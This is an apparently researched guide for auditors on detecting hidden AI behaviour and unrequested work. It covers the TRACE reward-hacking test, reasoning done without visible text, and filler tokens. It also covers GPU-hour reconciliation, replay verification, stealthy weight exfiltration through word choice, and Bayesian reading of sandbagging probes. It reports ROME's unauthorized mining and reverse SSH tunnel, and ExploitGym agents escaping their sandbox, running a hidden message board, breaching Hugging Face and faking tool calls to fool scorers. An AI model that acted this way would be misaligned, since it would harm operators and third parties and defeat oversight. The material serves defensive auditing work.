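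| Reward, honest response | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Reward, shortcut | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

To approximate the area, average the rewards at the two ends of each interval, multiply by the interval's width of 0.25, and add the results. The honest response scores

$$0.25 \times (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7) = 0.275,$$

and the shortcut scores

$$0.25 \times (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.975.$$

If the model's average score before training was 0.40, TRACE flags only the response that uses the shortcut. Both responses use 400 reasoning tokens, which take 8 seconds at 0.02 seconds per token, so neither elapsed time nor token count would distinguish them. When real models were trained, the TRACE score rose sharply once a model began to cheat, while the length of the chain of thought changed in much the same way for cheating and honest models.

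The researchers report results as an F1 score, which combines precision $P$, the share of flagged responses that really cheat, with the true-positive rate $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} .$$

They compared TRACE with a larger language model that read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating. These scores are for a three-billion-parameter model trained with the answer or solution in its prompts:

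| Task | TRACE | Language model reading the text |
|---|---|---|
| Math | Near 1.0 | About 0.7 |
| Code | About 0.6 | Below 0.1 |

The coding result is much better than the alternative but still poor. A test has an F1 of 0.6 if, for example, it catches 75 percent of cheating responses but half of the responses it flags are not cheating. In a more realistic setting, where only a quarter or half of the math training data contained a loophole, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

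To determine which responses had cheated, Wang and colleagues changed the conditions. When a hint had leaked the answer, they replaced it with a wrong one and checked whether the model then failed. An auditor who already suspects a particular leak can use this check directly. TRACE is useful when the loophole is unknown. In one trial, the researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed. It correctly identified the disguised problem numbers, but it did not find them when the groups were based on the text reader's judgments.

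TRACE is useful in fewer cases than its results might suggest. The auditor has to cut the model's reasoning short and make it answer from that point, which customers of a service with hidden reasoning generally can't do. A model can also get a high score without cheating if it can solve the problem in one forward pass or by guessing among listed options, or if it tends to recheck answers that are already right. If the model was already cheating before the training, the threshold will be too high. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, learned to exploit the "else" loophole without writing any reasoning, so there was nothing to cut.

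A low TRACE score doesn't mean that the written reasoning is complete. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) describes a difficult medical diagnosis for which the model needs its chain of thought. The patient's sex strongly influenced the answer, but the model almost never mentioned it as a reason. If the model needed most of its written reasoning to reach the answer, TRACE could classify the response as honest even though the reasoning left out one of the main influences.

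### Hard problems with no visible reasoning

Until recently, a model that wrote no reasoning could solve only fairly easy problems. This gave auditors some assurance, because a model would have had to work out a complicated plan in text that someone could read. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

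The Institute measured unwritten reasoning with math problems that models had to answer without showing their working. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best model tested solved problems that take such a student about 6 minutes. These times measure how hard the problems are for people, not how long Astra spends reasoning.

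*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* covers a wider range of tasks, using 37 benchmarks with estimates of how long each problem takes a person. The *time horizon* is the human time at which the model's success rate falls to 50 percent. The researchers fitted a logistic curve, which can be written as

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}} ,$$

where $p(t)$ is the success rate on problems that take a person time $t$, $h$ is the horizon, and $s$ is the steepness of the decline.

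For the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the fit gave a horizon of 2.5 hours and a steepness of 0.276. A curve this flat predicts that Astra would immediately solve 35 percent of problems that take a person 24 hours, which is hard to believe. The fit is unreliable because Astra scored at least 98 percent on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, and the suite has too few long problems to show where Astra begins to fail.

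The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with problems that take 2 to 96 hours, and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. This lowered the estimated horizon to about 19 minutes. Their best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5, whose 95 percent interval ran from under a minute to 62 minutes. One commenter objected that the assumed failures largely determine the result, and that Astra might well solve half of real problems that take 2 to 4 hours.

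The scores on individual benchmarks don't depend on that assumption. All of these are percentages of correct answers without a chain of thought:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM1k) | 84 | 97 |
| Competition math | 39 | 77 |
| Chains of lookups | 63 | 100 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) | 28 | 92 |
| Chess puzzles | 34 | 78 |
| Sudoku | 25 | 31 |
| KenKen (number puzzles) | 3 | 15 |

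The gains were large but varied by task, so an auditor can't use a model's performance on one kind of task to infer how much unwritten reasoning it can do on another. The gains also came sooner than the researchers had predicted. Their forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028.

In its documentation for Astra, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, OpenAI reports a "substantial decrease" from the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in how well monitors can use the chain of thought. The decrease appeared across most output lengths, so shorter outputs do not fully explain it.

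OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links performance without a chain of thought to *perplexity*, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. Models with lower perplexity after their initial training reasoned better without writing anything down, and some architecture changes had the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) collects further evidence for the connection and argues that all leading developers should publish data on it for their models. If the connection holds, models get better at reasoning without writing as their general ability improves, even if nobody trains them to hide their reasoning.

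### Meaningless tokens that improve answers

Unwritten reasoning is easiest to demonstrate when a model writes or reads extra tokens that contain no information about the problem. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reports such a test. The researchers added the numbers from 1 to $N$ to the end of each prompt and labeled them as filler. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points after correction for guessing:

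| Benchmark | Accuracy without filler | 10 numbers | 100 numbers | 500 numbers | 1,000 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition math | 77.1% | +2.1 | +9.5 | +12.4 | +11.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 89.4% | 0.0 | +3.7 | +3.7 | +2.7 |
| Strategic scheming, numeric answers | 92.5% | −14.2 | −10.4 | −3.8 | −7.5 |

With 500 numbers as filler, the 95 percent interval for the gain on competition math was 10.0 to 14.6 points, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Filler probably helps because the model runs every filler token through all its layers, which gives it extra room for intermediate results that attention can draw on when it produces the answer. This adds parallel computation but no further layers, which may be why the gains stop growing. The lower scores on the scheming questions show that filler can also lower performance, although that benchmark had only 106 questions.

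Resource tests can barely detect filler in the prompt. By Epoch AI's estimate for Claude Sonnet 5, reading 500 extra prompt tokens would take less than 0.01 seconds. If the model wrote 500 filler tokens itself, they would take 10 seconds at 0.02 seconds each and appear in the output count, although a reader would find nothing objectionable in them.

Text that adds nothing to the argument may still give the model room to compute, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a rambling passage is useless. The auditor can test this by running the model once with the passage replaced by neutral text of the same length and once with the passage deleted. If accuracy holds with the replacement but falls with the deletion, the model was probably using the extra tokens for computation rather than relying on what the passage said.

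OpenAI's usage records showed no hidden reasoning tokens for any of 71,000 samples in the filler runs, but outsiders can only roughly check those token counts from the elapsed time.

### What a correct short answer can mean

A model that correctly answers a hard question in one token may have a quick method for that type of problem. It may also have seen the problem in training, found the answer somewhere in the prompt, or worked through several steps in its activations. All four produce the same token count and about the same elapsed time. The auditor has to change the problem to tell them apart:

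| Explanation | What to change | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Use new problems that look similar but defeat the usual quick method | The model fails on these and still solves ordinary new problems |
| Memorization | Change the numbers so that the correct answer changes | The model gives the old answer or does much worse |
| A leaked answer | Remove the suspected hint, or replace it with a wrong one | The model fails or follows the wrong hint |
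| Unwritten reasoning | Use new problems with more and more dependent steps, with and without filler | The model still solves problems with several steps, and filler helps on the harder ones |

Suppose a model solves 45 of 50 published competition problems without visible reasoning, but only 20 after the auditor changes the numbers while keeping the problems equally hard. Memorization then probably accounts for more than half of the original successes. To explain the other 20, the auditor can look for leaked answers before testing for unwritten reasoning.

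Skill and unwritten reasoning differ only by degree, since both are computation inside the network. The number of dependent steps is a reasonable way to distinguish them. In the lookup task, where each result determines the next lookup, Astra made no errors even with ten steps. Some of its success at competition math could come from memory, because such problems are widely available, but inserting the numbers from 1 to 500 would not obviously improve pure recall.

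None of these explanations implies misconduct. Unwritten reasoning about a math problem is a capability, and it becomes evidence of hidden behavior only if other evidence, such as a change in the answer when the prompt names a particular company, shows that the model used it for an undisclosed purpose.

### How length penalties change the count

Tokens cost money, so developers have a reason to train models to reason briefly. In one experiment with the open model Qwen3-4B, researchers gave each answer to a math problem the reward

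$$R = \text{accuracy} \times \big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\big), \qquad z = \frac{\text{length} - \text{average length}}{\text{standard deviation}} .$$

Accuracy is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average and standard deviation are those of the lengths of correct answers to the same problem. The function $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. With $\alpha = 0.4$, a correct answer of average length earns 0.80, one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.89, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.71.

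Training of this kind lowers the token count, but sometimes this is because the model does less work, not because the problems have become easier for it or the missing reasoning has moved into its activations. The researchers gave Qwen3-4B a long text with one spelling mistake and asked it to count the mistakes. Before the training, it went through the text word by word and was right 94 percent of the time. Afterward it was right 84 percent of the time, and in half of its failures it had checked whole paragraphs at once. An auditor who saw only the shorter response and the lower score might suspect sandbagging.

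The effect on honesty is less clear. The same researchers tested whether a model that followed a hint to a multiple-choice question named the hint as its reason. Models trained to be brief named it more often, and about 59 percent of the improvement remained after the researchers accounted for the shorter answers. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes models whose chains of thought became less useful to monitors after compression. Further training that encouraged the text to retain information about the answer largely reversed this. *Monitoring Monitorability*, an earlier OpenAI study, found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. The harm may depend on whether the training removes repetition or the reasons for the answer, which can't be determined from a token count.

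Two models with the same architecture and accuracy can have very different reasoning token counts. The company Caveman retrained an open model to avoid repeated checks and dead ends. In *Introducing Caveling-2-Mini* (2026), it reports that the retrained model used 43.1 percent fewer reasoning tokens across nine benchmarks, with accuracy at 100.5 percent of the original's. If the original uses 2,000 tokens on a problem, the retrained model would use about 1,140, and an auditor comparing the two could mistake the missing 860 for hidden reasoning. Comparing suspect and control prompts on one version of one model is safer.

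### Models built to reason in their activations

Some models are designed to reason without writing their reasoning down. In *latent* reasoning, a few internal states (lists of numbers) replace the tokens of the chain of thought. A monitor has no text to read, so it must use a probe or try to translate the states into words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared monitors on these models and on ordinary ones, using math problems and questions with hints. The monitors' ability to detect reliance on the hint depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written.

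That result is encouraging for an investigator who has the model's weights, but it doesn't help an outside user, who loses the text and usually has nothing to replace it.

The exception is a model that repeats its layers a variable number of times. Suppose each run through the layers takes 0.02 seconds, and the model averages three runs per token on control prompts and five on suspect prompts. Over a 300-token answer, the suspect prompts need 600 more runs and take 12 seconds longer, although the token count is the same. The operator's logs or a careful timing experiment could reveal the extra computation, even if the visible text were identical.

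The number of runs would still have most of the weaknesses of a token count. It could rise because a prompt is unfamiliar or the model is uncertain, and training that penalizes computation could lower it. A higher number would show that the model did more work before a given token, but the auditor would need the activations to investigate what that work was for.

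## Finding unrequested work by agents in computing and network records

A model that only writes answers can do extra reasoning inside forward passes it makes anyway, without measurably increasing its resource use. An agent that runs programs also uses processor time, disk space, network connections and sometimes paid services. An operator who knows what users asked for can check whether records of this use fit those requests, without reading the agent's reasoning.

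### Matching requested work to resources used

For computing, the usual unit is the GPU hour, one GPU running for one hour. An operator can reconcile a day's use in five steps:

1. List every job that someone authorized.
2. Estimate how many GPU hours each job should have used, from the tokens or training steps it completed and the cost of similar past jobs.
3. Measure the GPU hours actually used, with a meter the agent can't alter.
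4. Subtract the estimate from the measurement, and compare the remainder with those of ordinary days.
5. If the remainder is unusually large, find the machines, programs and connections behind it.

If $G$ is the measured total, $g_j$ is the expected use of job $j$, and the remainders on ordinary days average zero with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the size of the discrepancy is

$$z = \frac{G - \sum_j g_j}{\sigma} .$$

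Suppose an agent secretly spends 40 GPU hours in one day mining cryptocurrency. The table uses invented figures, in GPU hours, to compare the effect on a single server and on a large cluster.

| | Server with 8 GPUs | Cluster with 1,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Requested training | 72 | 16,000 |
| Requested tests | 24 | 3,000 |
| Usual restarts and failed runs | 4 | 1,000 |
| Expected total | 100 | 20,000 |
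| Measured total | 140 | 20,040 |
| Unexplained | 40 | 40 |
| Standard deviation on ordinary days | 5 | 400 |
| $z$ | 8 | 0.1 |

The mining is obvious on the server but can't be detected from a day's use on the cluster. To reach a $z$ of 3 there, the agent would have to use 1,200 GPU hours a day, or 50 GPUs running around the clock. If it used 40 hours a day, reaching the same $z$ would require averaging over 900 days, even if ordinary use never drifted.

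Reconciling each job separately is much better. If the agent took the 40 hours during a job that normally uses 100, with a standard deviation of 5, that job would have a $z$ of 8 no matter how big the cluster was.

Whether unrequested work shows up also depends on what is measured. If the agent mines on an idle GPU already reserved for its task, a bill based on reserved time doesn't change, but the GPU's busy time or power draw would rise. If the agent instead takes time from a GPU that is busy training a model, total busy time may hardly change, but the training completes fewer steps per hour. The estimate in step 2 should therefore use the work completed, not the length of the reservation.

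Unexplained hours of computing often have ordinary causes, such as a program that keeps retrying a failed download or a process someone forgot to stop. Some unrequested work also uses almost no computing. Copying a password file takes a fraction of a second, so an operator would have to look for it in network and access records.

### Cryptocurrency mining during ROME's training

*Let It Flow* (2025), the paper on Alibaba's agent model ROME, reports a case of unauthorized cryptocurrency mining. The developers were training the model by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. They had seen nothing alarming in the training curves when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The violations included attempts to probe the internal network and traffic that resembled mining.

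The developers first suspected a misconfigured network rule or an outside intruder, but the violations kept recurring at irregular intervals over several training runs. When they compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records, the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. In the logs, they found the agent issuing the commands responsible. In one case it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection to an outside machine that lets that machine reach back in past the firewall. It had also diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining, although no prompt included instructions to do either.

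A match in timing can be weak evidence on its own. If agents were running code on at least one server 90 percent of the time, ten unrelated alerts would all coincide with code execution about 35 percent of the time. The paper doesn't give the number of alerts or how often agents ran code. The commands in the logs are stronger evidence because they connect particular traffic to particular actions.

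The paper also gives no figure for the GPU hours lost, so it's unclear whether reconciling GPU hours would have exposed the mining. The firewall could detect the mining because its traffic left the servers. An agent that misused GPUs without contacting anything outside its permitted environment would not have set off the same alarm.

### Which records exposed the July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They reached the internet through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its agents, and also used it as a message board. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the alerts that its staff received:

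| Date | What drew attention | Response |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | A port sweep, which checks machines for open network services | Staff traced it to ExploitGym agents and let the test continue |
| July 5 | Artifactory had become unavailable after heavy use by agents | Staff found an unauthorized user and plugins, then rebuilt the system; tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual identity-related requests from accounts linked to Artifactory | Staff investigated and stopped the tests |
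| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service | Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own break-in |

None of these alerts came during the main attack on Hugging Face, from July 11 to 13. The overload of Artifactory was the closest thing to a resource signal, and by then agents had held administrator access for more than a week. The overload could have had an innocent cause. Staff learned what had happened from the user accounts and plugins they found afterward.

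The earlier failure was mostly one of judgment. Responders had discovered on June 27 that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route through the network. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board, or understand its importance, when the tests resumed in July.

Hugging Face detected the attack independently. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a language model sorted the company's security alerts, and the combination of several signals exposed the intrusion. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, which showed what the attacker had done but not which model was responsible. The connection to OpenAI came from the matching credentials, an account on the outside storage service, and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, which also appeared in Hugging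 Face's investigation.

Some of the activity would have been hard to detect from traffic volume. One agent encrypted a 16-megabyte archive of private data, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public Hugging Face dataset. An upload of that size is tiny for a platform that distributes AI models. The agents also installed a script on Hugging Face's machines that checked for new commands every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day if it ran continuously. Such regular requests might stand out, but they went to a dataset on Hugging Face's own site, so a rule that flags unfamiliar destinations wouldn't catch them.

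Token counts would have been ambiguous too. OpenAI later found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the message board. But 93 percent of the tasks discussed there came from the 22 percent of ExploitGym tasks that no model had ever solved. An operator who saw an agent using far more tokens than usual could reasonably have assumed it was just stuck on a hard problem.

The agents' written reasoning was more informative, but OpenAI was not monitoring it for these tests. The company says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI expanded its monitoring after the incident, so that claim is not a fair measure of how well the monitor would detect something unfamiliar.

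### Gaps and forgeries in the agents' records

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined the agents' behavior with help from a Redwood Research employee. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. The investigators analyzed 1.2 million board entries and about 1,300 transcripts. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or verify its report, so the sequence of alerts rests on OpenAI's own account.

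The board was in a part of Artifactory that held about 20 million entries. From an initial inspection, METR judged that fewer than 5 percent of the non-message entries looked like ordinary package use. Installing a few packages shouldn't create thousands of directories, so a count of new entries per agent might have exposed the board. None of the alerts OpenAI describes used such a count.

Most of the transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, often because its container (the isolated system it worked in) had reset. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times from OpenAI.

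At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent, contained faked tool calls. Agents showed one command in the transcript while running another, to try to fool the test's automatic scorer. In one trial, the transcript showed a command to print "REAL" and then pause, but the output was "SPOOFTEST" and it came back immediately. A more careful agent could have faked the output too, but an independent record of the time would still have shown that the pause never happened.

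OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders or monitors. METR found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave it, although all the cases it identified were small tests. An operator should compare transcripts with records from outside the agent's container, such as firewall logs.

### Rerunning outputs to check which model produced them

Total compute use can match expectations even when some of it goes to unrequested work. Suppose a server should use 100 GPU hours to answer requests with a certain model. Someone who controls the server could substitute a version of the model that needs only 60 hours and use the other 40 to mine cryptocurrency, which would keep the total at 100.

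*Inference verification* can expose this kind of substitution. A trusted party takes a sample of the server's outputs, runs the declared model on the same inputs with the same settings, and checks whether the results agree. The results rarely match exactly, because GPUs round numbers and may add them in a different order each time. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs, even with random sampling turned off.

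Their method, Token-DiFR, measures how far each served token is from the one the trusted model would have chosen. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest result. The random numbers come from a *seed*, so a verifier who knows the seed can reproduce them. If the server returned token $c$ and the verifier gets token $v$, the difference is

$$\delta = (\ell_v + T g_v) - (\ell_c + T g_c) .$$

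Here $\ell$ is the model's score for a token, $g$ is the random number added to it, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is.

Suppose the temperature is 1 and the totals are 5.3 for "dog", 5.2 for "cat" and 2.1 for "eel". The verifier chooses "dog". If the server returned "cat", the difference is only 0.1, which rounding might explain, but rounding almost certainly can't explain the difference of 3.2 if it returned "eel". The verifier averages these differences over many tokens. It can process all the tokens of the finished answer in parallel, as it would a prompt, which takes less computing time than generating them.

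More than 98 percent of tokens matched between honest servers and the verifier. The number of tokens needed to detect a problem depended on its size:

| Change to the server | Tokens needed for reliable detection |
|---|---|
| Weights stored in 4 bits each instead of 16 | About 300 |
| The same change, with the server also sending compressed activations | 2 |
| Key-value cache stored in 8-bit numbers | About 1,000 to 5,000 |
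| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, for one model on mixed hardware | Not reliably detected with the standard score |

For the 4-bit model, the AUROC over false-positive rates of up to 1 percent was above 0.999. The activation check is more sensitive but shows only that the text is consistent with the model's computation. A server could output any text and then compute the correct activations for it.

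The method requires the model's weights, so customers of a closed model can't use it themselves. Karvonen and colleagues didn't test it with speculative decoding, which many services use. For open models, a customer who doesn't know the seed can still check answers generated at a temperature of zero, where the seed has no effect, but a dishonest provider could use the proper model only for those requests.

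### Data hidden in the choice of words

An attacker who controls a server can also leak stolen data through ordinary answers. When two words are about equally likely to come next, the attacker can choose one to encode 0 or the other to encode 1. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) used replay to limit this in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. For a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, they calculated that an attacker avoiding detection could use less than 0.5 percent of the output's capacity. Leaking a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate below 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 0.01 percent.

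A low error rate per token can still produce constant false alarms over many answers. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, measured honest servers running four models. Only 0.40 to 1.75 percent of tokens failed to match, but 41 to 87 percent of responses contained at least one mismatch. When they applied the earlier rule so that a single "dangerous" token raised an alarm, it flagged between 98 and 100 percent of honest streams of 250 responses. (Rinberg and colleagues had not specified how to combine results over time.)

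The newer method accumulates evidence across responses. It starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it after each response by

$$1 + \lambda (A - q) ,$$

where $A$ is 1 if the response contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, $q$ is an upper estimate of how often honest responses contain one, and $\lambda$ controls the size of the change. With $q = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 2$, a suspicious response multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other response multiplies it by 0.8. On an honest server with a rate of exactly 10 percent, the average multiplier is 1, so the score has no tendency to grow. If half the responses are suspicious, it passes 200 after about 14 responses.

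The full method averages seven such scores, each with a different minimum size for a mismatch to count, and raises an alarm when the average reaches 200. If the prompts and the serving system stay like those used for calibration, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 1 percent, however long monitoring continues.

The check caught every simulated attack by someone who didn't know the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 responses, with no false alarms. An attacker who knows the seed can restrict the changes to near-ties, where honest mismatches also occur. On one model, the check never detected such an attack within 250 responses, even at the highest rate tested, 0.0304 bits per token. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in about 8,400 tokens, or roughly 30 average responses. The check can therefore considerably slow the theft of a whole model, but it may not stop the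 theft of a password.

### A matching rerun does not explain the behavior

Successful verification is evidence that the declared model and settings produced a given text. It doesn't show what else the server was doing, so an operator still has to reconcile the GPU hours. It also doesn't show why the model wrote the text. If the declared weights contain a backdoor, the trusted copy does too and will reproduce the same answer. Rinberg and colleagues state that their scheme offers no protection if a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behavior.

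A mismatch doesn't establish a motive either. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being chosen and went undetected for weeks. Replay could have flagged that accidental fault, but probably not the commands that OpenAI's agents wrote while breaking into Hugging Face, because the declared models did generate them.

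## How much a positive result should change one's belief

The UK AI Security Institute's deception probe caught 88 percent of sandbagging runs and wrongly flagged 2 percent of normal ones. The probability that a flagged run is sandbagging depends on both rates and on how common sandbagging is among the runs the auditor tests.

### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule combines the two error rates with that starting probability, the *prior*. It is easiest to use with odds:

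$$\frac{P(H \mid F)}{P(\text{not } H \mid F)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(F \mid H)}{P(F \mid \text{not } H)}$$

$H$ means that the hidden behavior is present and $F$ means that the test raised a flag. The last fraction is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable a flag is with the behavior than without it. For the probe it is 0.88/0.02 = 44.

If 1 percent of runs are sandbagging, the prior odds are 1 to 99. A flag raises them to 44 to 99, which is a probability of about 31 percent. Equivalently, among 10,000 runs, the probe would flag 88 of the 100 sandbagging ones and 198 of the 9,900 normal ones, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

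| Probability before the test | After a flag | After no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 31% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 83% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 98% | 11% |

Nobody knows the right prior for sandbagging in commercial models, but an auditor can calculate the prior that a given conclusion would require. To be 90 percent sure that a run was sandbagging after one flag from this probe, the auditor would need to have believed beforehand that about 17 percent of such runs were.

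### Uncertain error rates

The 88 percent detection rate comes from only 17 sandbagging transcripts, so the probe's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64 to 99 percent. This uncertainty hardly matters with a 1 percent prior, because the probability of sandbagging after a flag would still be between about 24 and 33 percent.

The false-positive rate matters far more, because it is small and the formula divides by it. If the 2 percent came from one false alarm in 50 normal runs, its 95 percent confidence interval would be 0.05 to 10.6 percent, and the probability after a flag could be anywhere from 8 to 95 percent.

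Auditors need to test about 300 innocent cases without a single false alarm to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the false-positive rate is below 1 percent. Microsoft's backdoor scanner was tested on only 13 clean models, so its likelihood ratio could be as low as about 4.

The auditing game can't provide error rates. Taylor and colleagues point out that it had only ten model organisms, counting the practice round, and one blue team, which could not repeat the game without knowing the answers. They also tried noise injection and some of the probes only afterward, when they knew which models were sandbagging, so they don't regard success with those methods as strong evidence that a blue team would have won by using them.

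### Familiar cases and real ones

The Institute chose a threshold that 1 percent of ordinary chats would exceed, but the probe flagged 2 percent of normal runs on the hacking exercises. An auditor who still assumed a false positive rate of 1 percent would calculate a probability of 47 percent after a flag, instead of 31 percent.

The false-positive rate can shift much more than this. Chen and colleagues' anomaly detector was set to flag 5 percent of familiar harmless inputs, but it flagged 12 to 92 percent of unfamiliar harmless ones. If the probe's false-positive rate rose to 12 percent, its likelihood ratio would fall to about 7. At 92 percent, the probe would be slightly more likely to flag a normal run than a sandbagging one.

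The best protection is to set the threshold using honest runs of the same hard test. The auditor also has to check that the error rate stays put, which takes a lot of labeled data. Zeraatkar, Kamran and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Blindness*, a study of faults in malware detectors, give the approximate number of labeled cases needed to notice a change of $\epsilon$ in a rate $p$:

$$n \approx \frac{7.8\,p(1-p)}{\epsilon^2}$$

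Detecting a rise from 2 to 3 percent takes about 1,500 normal runs. Detecting a change of 0.1 percentage points takes more than 70,000 for any rate between 1 and 99 percent. A monitor in everyday use usually has no labels showing which runs are normal.

Auditors have little choice but to use model organisms to estimate the detection rate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They consider several workarounds valuable but insufficient on their own. A model that follows an instruction to fail may have different activations from one that decides to fail for its own reasons.

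If the probe caught only 44 percent of natural cases, a flag would still have a likelihood ratio of 22. The absence of a flag would be much weaker evidence, lowering a starting probability of 50 percent to 36 percent instead of 11. An unrealistic model organism is therefore a bigger problem for an auditor who wants to clear a model than for one interpreting a flag, if the false-positive rate is right.

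### When two signals are really one

Suppose long answers are five times as common with a certain hidden behavior as without it, and so are slow answers. An auditor with a prior of 10 percent sees an answer that is both long and slow. Multiplying the two ratios gives a combined ratio of 25, which raises the probability to 74 percent.

That calculation counts the same evidence twice. At 0.02 seconds per token, an answer of 2,000 tokens takes about 40 seconds whether or not the model is hiding anything, so someone who knows the length learns almost nothing from the time. The second ratio has to take the first signal into account:

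$$\text{LR}(A, B) = \frac{P(A \mid H)}{P(A \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(B \mid A, H)}{P(B \mid A, \text{not } H)}$$

If $A$ is the length and $B$ is the time, the second fraction is about 1, so the combined ratio stays at 5 and the correct probability is 36 percent. If the 2,000 tokens had taken 80 seconds, the time would provide new information, though possibly only about the server.

Ratios can be multiplied directly only if the signals are independent given the truth, meaning that a flag from one detector does not change the chance of a flag from the other, either among innocent cases or among guilty ones. Two independent detectors as good as the probe would have a combined ratio of 1,936, enough to raise a 1 percent prior to 95 percent. But if the second detector flags half of the innocent cases that the first one flags, and 88 percent of the guilty ones, the combined ratio is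 only 77 and the probability 44 percent. Before combining two detectors, an auditor should run both on innocent cases and count how often their false alarms coincide.

### Flagging a response and convicting a model

The probe's error rates apply to single transcripts. An honest model that attempts all 78 hacking exercises would have about a 79 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so finding at least one flag is almost no evidence against the model. If false alarms were independent, only about 2 percent of honest models would have five or more flagged transcripts, so the auditor could use five as the threshold.

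Flags on different answers from the same model often aren't independent, because a model's habits affect all its transcripts. In the auditing game, the probes responded to the double negatives of the innocent model Baobab. If one innocent model in ten has a habit that sets off a detector on most of its answers, the false-positive rate for models can't fall below 10 percent, however many answers the auditor examines. The likelihood ratio therefore can't exceed 10, and a positive result can't raise a 1 percent prior above about 9 percent. Running Baobab's test another hundred times would measure its flag rate very precisely, but the auditor has to test other innocent models to learn how many have a similar rate.

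Repeated sampling is more useful for finding out what a model can do. A sandbagging model that gives the right answer in 5 percent of attempts has a 64 percent chance of doing so at least once in 20 attempts. An honest model that can solve the problem only 5 percent of the time has the same chance, so a right answer shows that the model can solve the problem but not whether it was sandbagging.

### Running many tests at once

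An auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding will probably run many tests. With 20 independent detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 2 percent, a model with no hidden behavior has a 33 percent chance of being flagged at least once. A model with one hidden behavior, which one of the detectors catches 88 percent of the time, has a 92 percent chance of being flagged at least once. The likelihood ratio for at least one flag is therefore about 2.8, which raises a 1 percent prior to less than 3 percent.

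A report that mentions only the detector that fired would imply a ratio of 44. Auditors should therefore state how many detectors, layers, thresholds and candidate triggers they tried. They can then repeat the test that fired on new prompts, with the threshold fixed in advance. Repeating it will expose most chance results, although a model with an odd habit would trigger the detector again.

### The precedent of processor performance counters

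Computer security researchers have already tried to detect malware from similar signals. Modern processors contain *hardware performance counters*, which record low-level events such as failed lookups in fast memory. The counters were designed for tuning software, but researchers began training malware classifiers on the counts. *On the Performance of Malware Detection Classifiers Using Hardware Performance Counters* (Zeraatkar, Ramu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early study that reported 90 percent accuracy.

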